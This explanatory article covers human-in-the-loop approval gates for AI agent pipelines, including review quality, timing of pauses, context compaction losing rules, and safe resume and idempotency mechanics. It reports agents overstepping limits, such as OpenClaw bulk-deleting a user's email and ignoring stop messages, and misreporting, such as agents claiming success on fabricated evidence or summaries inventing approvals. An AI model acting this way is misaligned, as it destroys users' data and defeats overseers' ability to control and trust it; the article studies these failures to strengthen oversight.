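# Pausing AI agent pipelines for human review: when to stop and what the reviewer needs to know

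## What happens when an agentic pipeline pauses for a person?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose actions toward a goal and software tools to carry them out. It may look up records, run code, send messages or move money, often in a long chain of steps that each depend on the last result. Many agents stop at certain points so that a person can approve, change or refuse the next action. Companies add these stops because agents make mistakes, and a wrong payment or a deleted database can be hard or impossible to undo. People usually call this a "human in the loop". Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause during a run to ask for approval.

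Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken. The agent reads the complaint, checks the order, compares the purchase date with the returns policy and drafts a decision to refund $180. Then it stops so that a clerk can review the draft before the shop sends any money. This is an *agentic pipeline*, a series of steps that ends in a result or an effect on the world, where the agent chooses some of the steps at run time. The shop's programmers may have required the order check in every case but let the agent decide whether to ask this customer for a photograph.

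A *tool call* is a request the agent makes to a piece of software. Checking the order is one tool call and paying the refund is another. Each call includes the name of the tool and its arguments, which for the payment would be the order number, the amount and the receiving account. The *trace* is the record of the agent's steps, calls, results and stated reasons. An *approval gate* is a point where the pipeline cannot continue until someone answers. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses the broader term "checkpoint", which also covers pauses where the agent needs information rather than permission.

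The person who answers at the gate is the *reviewer*. With coding agents, this is usually the person who set the task, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that such tools blur the line between user and overseer. In the refund example, the customer started the case and the agent did the work, so the clerk begins the review knowing nothing about either.

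### From trigger to resumption

A pause begins with a trigger, often a rule that someone wrote in advance, such as one requiring approval for every call to the payment tool. Wang and colleagues found products that request approval before every action and others that check commands against a list of dangerous patterns. Some let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, and request approval only when an action would reach outside it. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe how a pause can also start without such a rule. An agent can ask for help when it is uncertain, and the orchestrator, the software that coordinates a pipeline's agents, can call for a review when costs rise or behaviour looks unusual.

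The pipeline pauses after the agent has composed the call and before the tool runs. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal agents that pauses at this point. The software stores the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the agent's reason for the call, then sends the user a request. In the shop, the agent has already chosen an amount and an account, but the payment system has received nothing. The run's *saved state* is the stored data from which it can later continue. The *approval request* is what the clerk sees on the screen, including the answers the clerk can choose from.

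The wait may last seconds or weeks, but other work need not stop. In the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sets out for company software, the agent receives a notice that approval is pending and can turn to other work or tell the user about the delay. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends something similar and adds a requirement that the software trace which later actions depend on the one on hold. The reason it gives is that an organisation has an incentive to remove gates if every gate stops the whole operation.

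Sometimes the reviewer doesn't answer. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for programmers by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes an expense claim much like the refund. The program validates the claim, waits up to seven days for a decision and processes the payment if the claim is approved. In another example, the system sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the claim after 24. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives similar advice, and its usual fallback for an unanswered request is to block the operation.

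The pipeline resumes once the reviewer answers. If the reviewer approves the call, the tool runs with the stored arguments. If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the denial, preferably with a reason, and can try another course or explain the outcome to the customer. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) divides an irreversible call into request, decision, execution and audit, with a shared identifier that links the records. It separates the decision from the execution because an approved call can still fail, for example if a file has since disappeared or the network is down. A log containing only the clerk's approval would therefore not show that the customer got the money.

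### What the reviewer can answer

Software can offer the reviewer more than yes and no. In the refund case there are five useful answers.

| Answer | What the clerk does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Accepts the $180 refund as drafted | The payment tool runs with the stored arguments |
| Refuse | Turns the refund down, ideally with a reason | No money moves, and the agent can write to the customer |
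| Edit | Lowers the amount to $90 because only one part broke | The payment tool runs with the new amount |
| Ask for more | Requests a photograph of the damage | The agent obtains it and submits a new request |
| Take over | Phones the customer and settles the case by hand | The agent stops, or continues from the clerk's result |

Products differ in how many of these they support. Wang and colleagues describe a choice between allow and deny as the minimum. The most common version also lets the user allow the same kind of action for the rest of the session or permanently. That is a much bigger decision than it looks, since a clerk who clicks "always allow" on one refund also approves refunds that no customer has yet requested. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer edit the arguments before approving. Devin, a coding agent, accepts comments on its plans. In AWS's "return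 of control", the agent service hands the proposed call back to the surrounding application, which can show it to a person, modify it or reject it.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists "meaningful alternatives" among the requirements of oversight. Without them, a clerk who thinks a $90 refund is fair, but can only approve or reject a larger one, must either overpay the customer or refund nothing.

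### Before, during and after

At an approval gate, a person reviews an action before the agent takes it. A person can also monitor the agent during its run, such as a supervisor who watches a live feed of refund cases and stops one that looks odd, or review the work afterwards, such as an auditor who checks last week's payments. "Human in the loop" can mean any of these. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that reviewers have different information at each stage, so someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in a particular argument. For example, a clerk who approved refunds for broken coffee machines would not learn from the plan that the agent later entered $1,800 instead of $180.

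The timing of a review also determines what the person can still change. Review beforehand can prevent a bad payment, and monitoring can prevent it if the supervisor is quicker than the agent. After the payment, a reviewer can only find it and try to recover it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore denies that a person who arrives after the consequential change has meaningful control. That seems too strong where an action is easy to reverse. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommended a ledger of the agent's actions as a lighter measure than approval, because it lets the user see many more actions without slowing the agent much. Their condition was that actions a person can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly calls for confirmation before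 high-impact actions when an agent does things that nobody can undo.

How people divide their effort between these moments is a question for observation, and there is little of it so far. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about their work with coding agents. They found four forms of oversight:

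- **Prior limits.** Before handing over a task, developers restrict what the agent may do and give it standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone.
- **Joint planning.** Developers draft a plan with the agent, break the task into small pieces and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves. They do this partly to have less to check and repair later.
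- **Live monitoring.** This was rare. Most participants never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked did so in passing. One found that an agent which had gone astray could not be redirected, and so stopped it and started again with a new prompt.
- **Later review.** Participants talked about this most. They compared the code before and after the agent's changes, ran tests and sent faulty work back, which meant checking everything again because the agent might have altered other parts too.

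Developers varied widely in how thoroughly they reviewed the work later. One reported reading and approving every line in serious projects. Many relied on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or a passed test as proof that the code was correct. Another developer delivered a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing all the lines and deciding that they "looked legit".

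The study is small, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Participants mostly gave agents short tasks, some lasting under a minute, which may explain why so few watched them live. The interviewers also asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the division into four forms of oversight partly reflects their questions. The interviews show that these practices exist, but not how common they are or how many errors they catch. Even so, approval of single actions is not a separate form among the four. Much of what people regard as oversight happens away from the approval gate, and it affects how much reviewers have to catch there. For example, if the shop caps the refund tool at $200, clerks don't need to watch for a refund of $1,800.

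### From levels of automation to AI agents

Engineers studied how to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank's widely cited scale ranked automation in ten levels along a single dimension, and critics later faulted it for implying that more automation must mean less human control. Mitchell and colleagues recount that in 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, on the grounds that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. Mitchell and colleagues trace today's human in the loop to aviation, where the person prevents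 accidents, and to debates about autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack. The idea also comes from machine learning, where people's responses serve as training data. In a 2023 OpenAI paper, Shavit and colleagues applied the idea to agents built on language models. They called approval a standard way to limit egregious failures, but left open how to give the user enough context and how to keep approvals from becoming a "rubber stamp".

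Agents have changed considerably since then. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues wrote that systems like GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, whereas Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour run by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Approval gates are now an ordinary product feature, but Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted standard for how a run should pause, what the reviewer should see and how the run should resume. Developers have also begun to replace the human reviewer with an *automated reviewer*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of Codex in which a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or denies actions that cross the sandbox boundary. Automated reviewers make the older question of how useful human review is more pressing, because the two can't be compared without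 an answer to it.

### When a review is substantive

A review is *substantive* when the person understands the proposal and its effects, could recognise a bad one, and has the time and authority to change what happens. This definition rests mainly on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists to reduce risk and ask what a person needs to do that reliably. The person must have an action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know about the danger and the remedy (epistemic access), be able to carry the action out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). They argue that the first three together are enough to make someone morally responsible. If they are right, a shop that deprives its clerk of one of these conditions loses the protection of the review and has weaker grounds for blaming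 the clerk.

The refund clerk could lack understanding because the request reads only "Refund $180 on this order?" and doesn't show that the money would go to a different account from the one that paid. AWS warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see the proposed action without the reasoning, the data sources or the possible consequences. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, so the clerk must know enough to judge the refund but doesn't need to know how the model works.

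Full information would not help a clerk who could not recognise a bad refund. A new employee might read the whole file without knowing that the shop excludes clearance goods from refunds. To check for this, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that reviewers should be able to do the task unaided, and that the organisation should occasionally plant known faults and count how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, which would make it harder for the clerk simply to accept the draft.

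Even a competent clerk can run out of time. With 300 requests in an eight-hour shift, each gets just over a minute and a half, and checking an order properly may take five minutes. The clerk also has to stay attentive, which Sterz and colleagues count as part of self-control. They give the example of a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar requests, is a closely related problem.

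The working definition has a real gap because it leaves out fitting intentions. A clerk who splits the proceeds with a dishonest customer may understand the refund and have the time and authority to reject it, but approve it anyway. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that interface designers may not be able to stop such people, but suggests that more satisfying work would make good intentions more likely.

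Finally, the clerk may lack authority. For example, a manager who has promised fast refunds might reverse every refusal by default. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to influence a system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise calls for reviewers to have authority to intervene, a means of changing the outcome, usable evidence, and time to assess it. These accounts agree closely, but they are arguments about what review requires, not measurements of how often reviewers have it. Whether the clerk can change the outcome depends as much on the pipeline as on the clerk's rank. If the agent emails the customer a promise of $180 before it reaches the gate at the payment tool, the clerk can still withhold the money, but the shop has already promised it.

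## Why is it hard to stop an agent at the right moment?

A pause can come too early, before the agent has proposed anything a person could judge, or too late, after the action has taken effect. The time between the two can be very short. If the shop's agent promises the refund before it reaches the gate, for example, the pause comes too late.

Suppose the customer bought two coffee machines, one for $180 and one on clearance, which the shop doesn't refund. The clearance machine broke, but the agent opens the order for the other one. The run might go like this:

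| Time | What the agent does | What the clerk could do if the run paused here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Receives the complaint | Read it, but there is no proposal to judge |
| 5 s | Opens the wrong order | Spot the mistake by comparing the order with the complaint |
| 12 s | Checks the returns policy | Agree that the policy covers this order, which it does |
| 20 s | Drafts a $180 refund | Judge the whole proposal before it has any effect |
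| 24 s | Emails the customer that the money is coming | Withhold the money and break the promise |
| 27 s | Pays the refund | Try to recover the money |

The best time to pause is between 20 and 24 seconds into the run. Even then, the clerk has to notice an error that entered 15 seconds earlier and that every later step relied on. A programmer who knows the steps in advance can add a pause for review at that point, but when the agent chooses its own steps, nobody knows beforehand where the pause should go.

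### Agents act faster than people read

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, about one every 13 seconds. A supervisor who read each action as it happened would have time for little else. People also run several agents at once, and five agents at that pace would produce an action about every three seconds. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani) describes coding tools in which each agent works on its own copy of the code, and others that take tasks from a queue and involve a person only when something fails.

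The most detailed figures on how people handle this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

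Most users can therefore look at the result within a minute. The problem is with the longest runs, where an agent working for 45 minutes at the simulated company's pace would take about 200 actions.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but many users turn this off as they gain experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
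| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving single actions to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The numbers are also consistent with other explanations. Someone who approves every action has less reason to interrupt, and Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents live. An interruption rate also doesn't measure whether users stepped in soon enough. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

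The agent also stopped itself to ask for clarification. It did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, only 11% of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation before acting. More often it offered a choice between approaches (35%) or asked for test results and other diagnostic information (21%). Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

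In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. If that is right, stopping an agent late usually leads to little more than some rework. People also appeared to supervise agents less on harder work in this sample, with a person involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and for privacy reasons nobody at Anthropic could read the underlying sessions. Claude also tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of calls involving a person are probably lower.

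### Errors start early and surface late

Even a slow agent would be hard to stop at the right moment if its mistakes didn't show. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three agent programs. For each run, a model drafted labels marking the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Two people then checked the labels against the full record of the run.

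Half of the failed runs contained the decisive error by step 7. The median point of no recovery was around step 12, and the first visible sign came around step 16. The median failed run went on until step 27. Agents usually had very little time to correct themselves. The median gap between the error and the point of no recovery was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

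In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. By step 6 it was working in the wrong folder, and it wrote every page there over the next 16 steps. To anyone who checked at step 10, the agent would have seemed to be making good progress. The first error message didn't appear until step 23, when the agent tried to add the finished site to the repository.

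Zhao and colleagues define the point of no recovery by what the agent did afterward. A person who paused the run at step 10 and knew about the wrong folder could still have fixed the problem easily. People supervising a run may therefore have more time to intervene than these figures indicate, as long as the agent hasn't done anything irreversible.

Software may not warn the reviewer in time. Zhao and colleagues showed a second model the first part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they reached it. Telling the model the task's requirements, rather than only its name, raised its catch rate from 18.2% to 28.8%. A reviewer who doesn't know what the agent was supposed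 to do is probably at the same disadvantage.

Stopping at the first error is not a good rule either. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered, taking a median of five steps to do so. Pausing at each of these errors would interrupt many runs that were going to succeed anyway. Waiting for the agent's final report is worse, because in 26% of the failed runs the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. The models date from 2025, and even the best combination of model and program solved only 45% of the tasks, so the exact timings may not hold for newer agents.

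The pattern in teams of agents looks similar. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six such systems. In the larger of their two collections, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared about two-thirds of a run later. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the faulty information and used it again. In 72% of the runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

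An early pause would have been right in some of these cases. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task at the start. A person could have caught this before the team did any work by comparing two short texts, the original task and the manager's version. All these figures rest on weaker evidence than the coding study's because Claude did the labelling and no one checked its consistency. In the runs where people had also labelled the decisive step, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the starting point Claude chose was within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

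OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the whole run so far, because some harm is visible only across several steps. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no rate. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and trained them to remember better.

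### Summaries can drop or invent instructions

An instruction to ask before acting can disappear partway through a run. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a run approaches that limit, many agent programs have a model summarise the history and then discard most of the original, a step called *compaction*. The agent continues from the summary, which may omit the instruction and which often no one has read.

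*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow rules after compaction. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company or a $100 limit on purchases, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models complied with the request when the full history was in view. After compaction, they complied in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

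Leaving rules out of the summary quite clearly caused the violations. In a check of 81 compacted runs, agents broke none of the rules the summary had kept and 40% of those it had dropped. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen deliberately left it out of the summary, and in none when Chen put it back.

Rules in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, were safe because compaction leaves that message alone. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rule came from the user during the conversation, and by 45 points when it came from a memory entry. The increase was much smaller for rules against plainly dangerous acts, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, since models tend to refuse those requests anyway. A rule like "Ask me before you delete anything" lacks that protection, because deleting email is normal for an assistant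 and only the user's instruction makes it wrong.

Chen kept the summaries very short, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for everyday products. At 300 words, the summaries retained 88% of the rules, compared with 23% at 15 words.

A summary can also contain restrictions or approvals that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open-weight models office and coding tasks, with a ledger of which actions needed approval, and compared the agents' own summaries with that ledger. Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's. Invented approvals were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. An invented restriction can cause a needless pause, while an invented approval can remove a necessary one.

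In one task, a colleague approved a rename at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3. The agent's summary mentioned the approval but left out the withdrawal. Chu restarted the run from that summary four times, and the agent carried out the rename twice. It never carried out the rename when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Across two sets of such cases, the replacement reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. A later set showed a weaker effect, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Chu decided to pool the first two sets only after seeing other results, so the effect's size is uncertain. For invented restrictions, the test Chu had planned in advance found no significant effect.

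Larger models make these errors too. Chu reports that OpenAI flagged 2.15% of the summaries one of its models wrote during training, and 0.27% of another's, because they contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. Chu also found a partial remedy for invented restrictions, which was to replace the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' instructions with one explaining where such requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

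### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an agent that she had told to ask first. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her main posts with a description of her screenshot, and PC Gamer quotes a later reply. Together they give this sequence:

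1. For weeks, Yue used the agent on a "toy inbox" without trouble.
2. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".
3. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.
4. The agent began to delete emails in bulk. One command in the screenshot was labelled as trashing everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep.
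5. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on.
6. She ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that the weeks of success had made her overconfident.

Press accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that it deleted her "entire inbox", while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported that thousands of messages vanished as she watched. TechBriefly (2026) put the number at more than 200. The posts that Willison and PC Gamer quote contain no figure. One possible source is the agent's apology, which mentioned trashing and archiving "hundreds of emails", according to an unofficial OpenClaw site. The AI Incident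 Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

The claim that compaction played a role also comes from Yue. CoClaw, another unofficial site, points out that the public documents don't independently confirm it. It is plausible, since Chen's experiments produced the same failure under controlled conditions, and instructions from the user were affected most.

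### Requested stops and enforced stops

Yue's original instruction and her later messages were *requested stops*, which work only if the agent reads and follows them. With an *enforced stop*, software outside the model can hold back a tool call, withdraw the agent's access to an account or end the program, regardless of what is in the model's context or what it outputs. The gate in front of the shop's payment tool is an enforced stop. Yue had asked for something like it, but by her account nothing in the software held the delete commands until she answered.

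OpenClaw had an enforced stop that Yue could have used from her phone. A reply to her post, quoted by PC Gamer, said that the single word "stop" aborts whatever the agent is doing. Other readers told her the command was hard-coded, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. In the screenshot, Yue never sent the word alone. A test version that OpenClaw (2026) released just after the incident added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that abort a run, so two of her three messages would now work as enforced stops. The third, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the phrases in the release notes.

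A frightened user can't be expected to know which words the software will treat as a command to stop and which it will pass to the model as ordinary conversation. A stop button would avoid this problem if it stopped the program directly instead of sending the agent another message.

After the incident, the agent saved Yue's instruction as a permanent rule in its memory file, which Tom's Hardware describes as effectively surviving compaction. That should help if the software reloads the file after each compaction, because the models in Chen's tests always followed a rule that was in their context. But the agent could still ignore the rule. For an action such as bulk deletion, it would be safer for the email tool to block the action until a person approves it.

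But enforced stops can interrupt a job halfway. Suppose the shop's software ends a run just after the payment goes out and before the agent records it. The case still looks unpaid, and the next agent to open it may pay again. In the simulated software company, the agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run ended with the task undone and the account still renamed. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would not have changed the name back, because the account was in another system. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite work in which restored agents repeated actions that had already taken effect, including payments, so resuming safely takes more than a copy of the agent's memory.

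When there is time, it is better to stop an agent between actions, after the software has recorded the last one. In an emergency, waiting for that point can do more damage than stopping partway through. The shop should let the software finish recording a payment, which takes a second and may prevent a double refund. Yue had no reason to wait, because the agent's next good stopping point was the end of a loop that would have cleared out all her old mail.

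## How does software pause a run and resume it safely?

Software that enforces a stop has to hold back a single tool call, possibly for days, and then run it once, exactly as the reviewer approved it. Holding the call back is fairly easy, but most problems come later, when a server restarts, the network loses a reply, or the facts behind the approval change.

### From the tool call to the answer

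In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a programmer can require approval for every call to a tool or write a small function that decides from the call's arguments whether approval is needed. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the SDK applies this rule when a call is about to run. If the call needs approval and nobody has decided yet, the SDK records it instead of running it. The same happens when one agent delegates work to another, so a refund can't skip approval by going through a second agent.

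Checks placed away from the tool can leave gaps. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that checks on an agent's input run only for the first agent in a chain, and advises programmers to put validation next to the tool that causes the effect. The gate must also be the only route to the tool. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls several tools. *How Code Mode works* explains that this program never receives the tools' passwords and by default has no other network access, so every call passes through the runtime, the software that executes the program and applies the gates.

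Next, the software saves the run. OpenAI's SDK can convert the run's state to text, which the programmer stores in a file or database. The text includes data from the surrounding application, so OpenAI advises against keeping secrets in that data. If the shop updates its agent while a refund waits over the weekend, the new version may not be able to read the old state. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state and keeping the older code available.

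The software then notifies the reviewer. If it crashes at this point, it can send the request twice. *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, Phillip's guide to the Temporal platform for long-running programs, gives each notification an identifier to prevent this.

When a run pauses in Temporal, the machine hands it back to a central server and is free for other work, while a timer in the database tracks the deadline. Phillip writes that this works the same way for five seconds or five months. A program that waited in memory would occupy a server the whole time and lose the run if that server failed.

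When the clerk answers, the software has to match the answer to the right request. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* accepts an answer only if its identifier matches the pending request's. LangGraph, a LangChain library for arranging an agent's work as a graph of steps, similarly uses identifiers for pauses in parallel branches. But when a single step contains several pauses, it matches answers by their order. If the program skips the first question when it reruns the step, the clerk's "yes" to an apology email could count as a "yes" to the refund.

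An answer can also arrive just as the deadline passes. Temporal's *Approval Pattern* lists this race among the problems programmers otherwise have to manage themselves. A simple solution is to let each request leave the pending state only once, so the first event counts and the second has no effect.

In outline, the mechanism looks like this:

```
on_tool_call(call):
    if not needs_approval(call):
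        return run_tool(call)
    request = {id: new_id(), call: call,
               conditions: safety_conditions(call),
               expires: now() + 24 hours}
    save(run_state, request, status = "pending")
    notify(reviewer, request)
    stop()                            # no process stays open

on_answer(request_id, answer):        # a timer sends "expired"
    request = load(request_id)
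    if not change_status(request, from = "pending", to = answer):
        return                        # already answered or expired
    if answer == "approved":
        result = run_tool_if(request.conditions, request.call,
                             key = request.id)
    else:
        result = "not approved: " + answer
    resume(run_state, result)
```

`run_tool_if` is the difficult part because it has to check that the action is still safe and carry it out without letting anything change in between. If the program crashes before it records the result, a recovery job has to call the function again without paying the customer twice.

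### What runs again after a pause

"Resume" means different things in different frameworks:

| Framework | Where the pause goes | What the framework saves | What runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Anywhere the programmer calls `interrupt()`, including inside a tool | The graph's state, under an identifier for the run | The whole step that contains the pause, from its first line |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Before a tool that needs approval | The run's state, including earlier decisions and application data | Nothing, since the run continues from the interrupted point |
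| Cloudflare Code Mode | Before a tool method that needs approval | The model's program and a log of its calls and results | The whole program, but completed calls return their logged results |
| Temporal | Wherever the programmer writes a wait | A history of the run's events | The coordinating code, which rebuilds its state from the history |

LangGraph's behaviour is the easiest to get wrong because code before the pause runs again on resume. If the shop emails the customer and then requests refund approval in the same step, LangGraph sends the email, pauses, and sends it again when the clerk answers. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause or in a separate step. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer had found the same workaround but complained that it "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime".

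LangGraph pauses a run by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. If a programmer wraps the pause in code that catches every exception, that code catches the pause too. The signal then never reaches the graph, and the run continues without approval, even though the approval gate may look correct in the code.

Code Mode doesn't send a second email, because the log already contains the first one's result. However, the program must make the same calls in the same order on both passes. If it calculates the refund from the current time, for example, it might propose $180 on the first pass and $175 on the second. Code Mode compares each call with the log and ends the run if the tool or the arguments differ. This prevents the runtime from applying the clerk's approval to a refund the clerk never saw.

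The same check can stop a harmless program if it makes several calls at once and they arrive in a different order on the second pass, so Cloudflare advises making calls one at a time if the run might pause. Temporal also requires its coordinating code to behave identically on every replay, so programmers must put network calls and other outside effects into separate units called activities. If a machine crashes partway through an activity, Temporal may run it again. None of the four frameworks can therefore guarantee on its own that an outside action happens only once.

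### How to avoid paying twice

Suppose the clerk approves the $180 refund and the shop's software sends the bank a transfer request. The bank makes the transfer, but its reply gets lost in the network and the software reports a timeout. The shop can't distinguish this from a transfer that never happened. If the agent tries again, the customer receives $360 on a single approval.

An *idempotency key* prevents a retry from sending the same payment twice. The software sends an identifier such as "refund-7731" with the payment, and the bank stores it with the result. If the same identifier arrives again, the bank returns the first result and sends no more money. The payment company Stripe uses such keys and rejects a repeated key if the payment details have changed, so a retry can't alter the amount.

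A capable agent might instead check whether the money has gone before it tries again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 simulated runs. The agents billed customers, sent emails, opened support tickets and released software, while the test environment caused various network faults. For the six most capable models, the rate of duplicate actions depended heavily on the fault:

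| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still in progress after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The agents nearly always checked before retrying, which was enough when only the reply was lost. When the first request was still in progress, the check found nothing, the agent sent a second request, and both took effect. Li proves that checking cannot prevent this unless the agent knows how long a request can remain in progress. Waiting helps if that limit is short. In runs where the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking still duplicated the action in 16% of cases.

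Keys worked much better. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key the first time or made up a new one for the retry. Reusing the original key produced no duplicates in 432 retries of requests that were still in progress.

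The agent's own report is a poor safeguard against duplicate actions, because agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. Asking a simulated operator for help was more useful. Capable agents did this in 87% of runs with faults where the service offered no way to check whether an action had gone through. They duplicated 13% of the actions they could not check, compared with about 30% of those they could.

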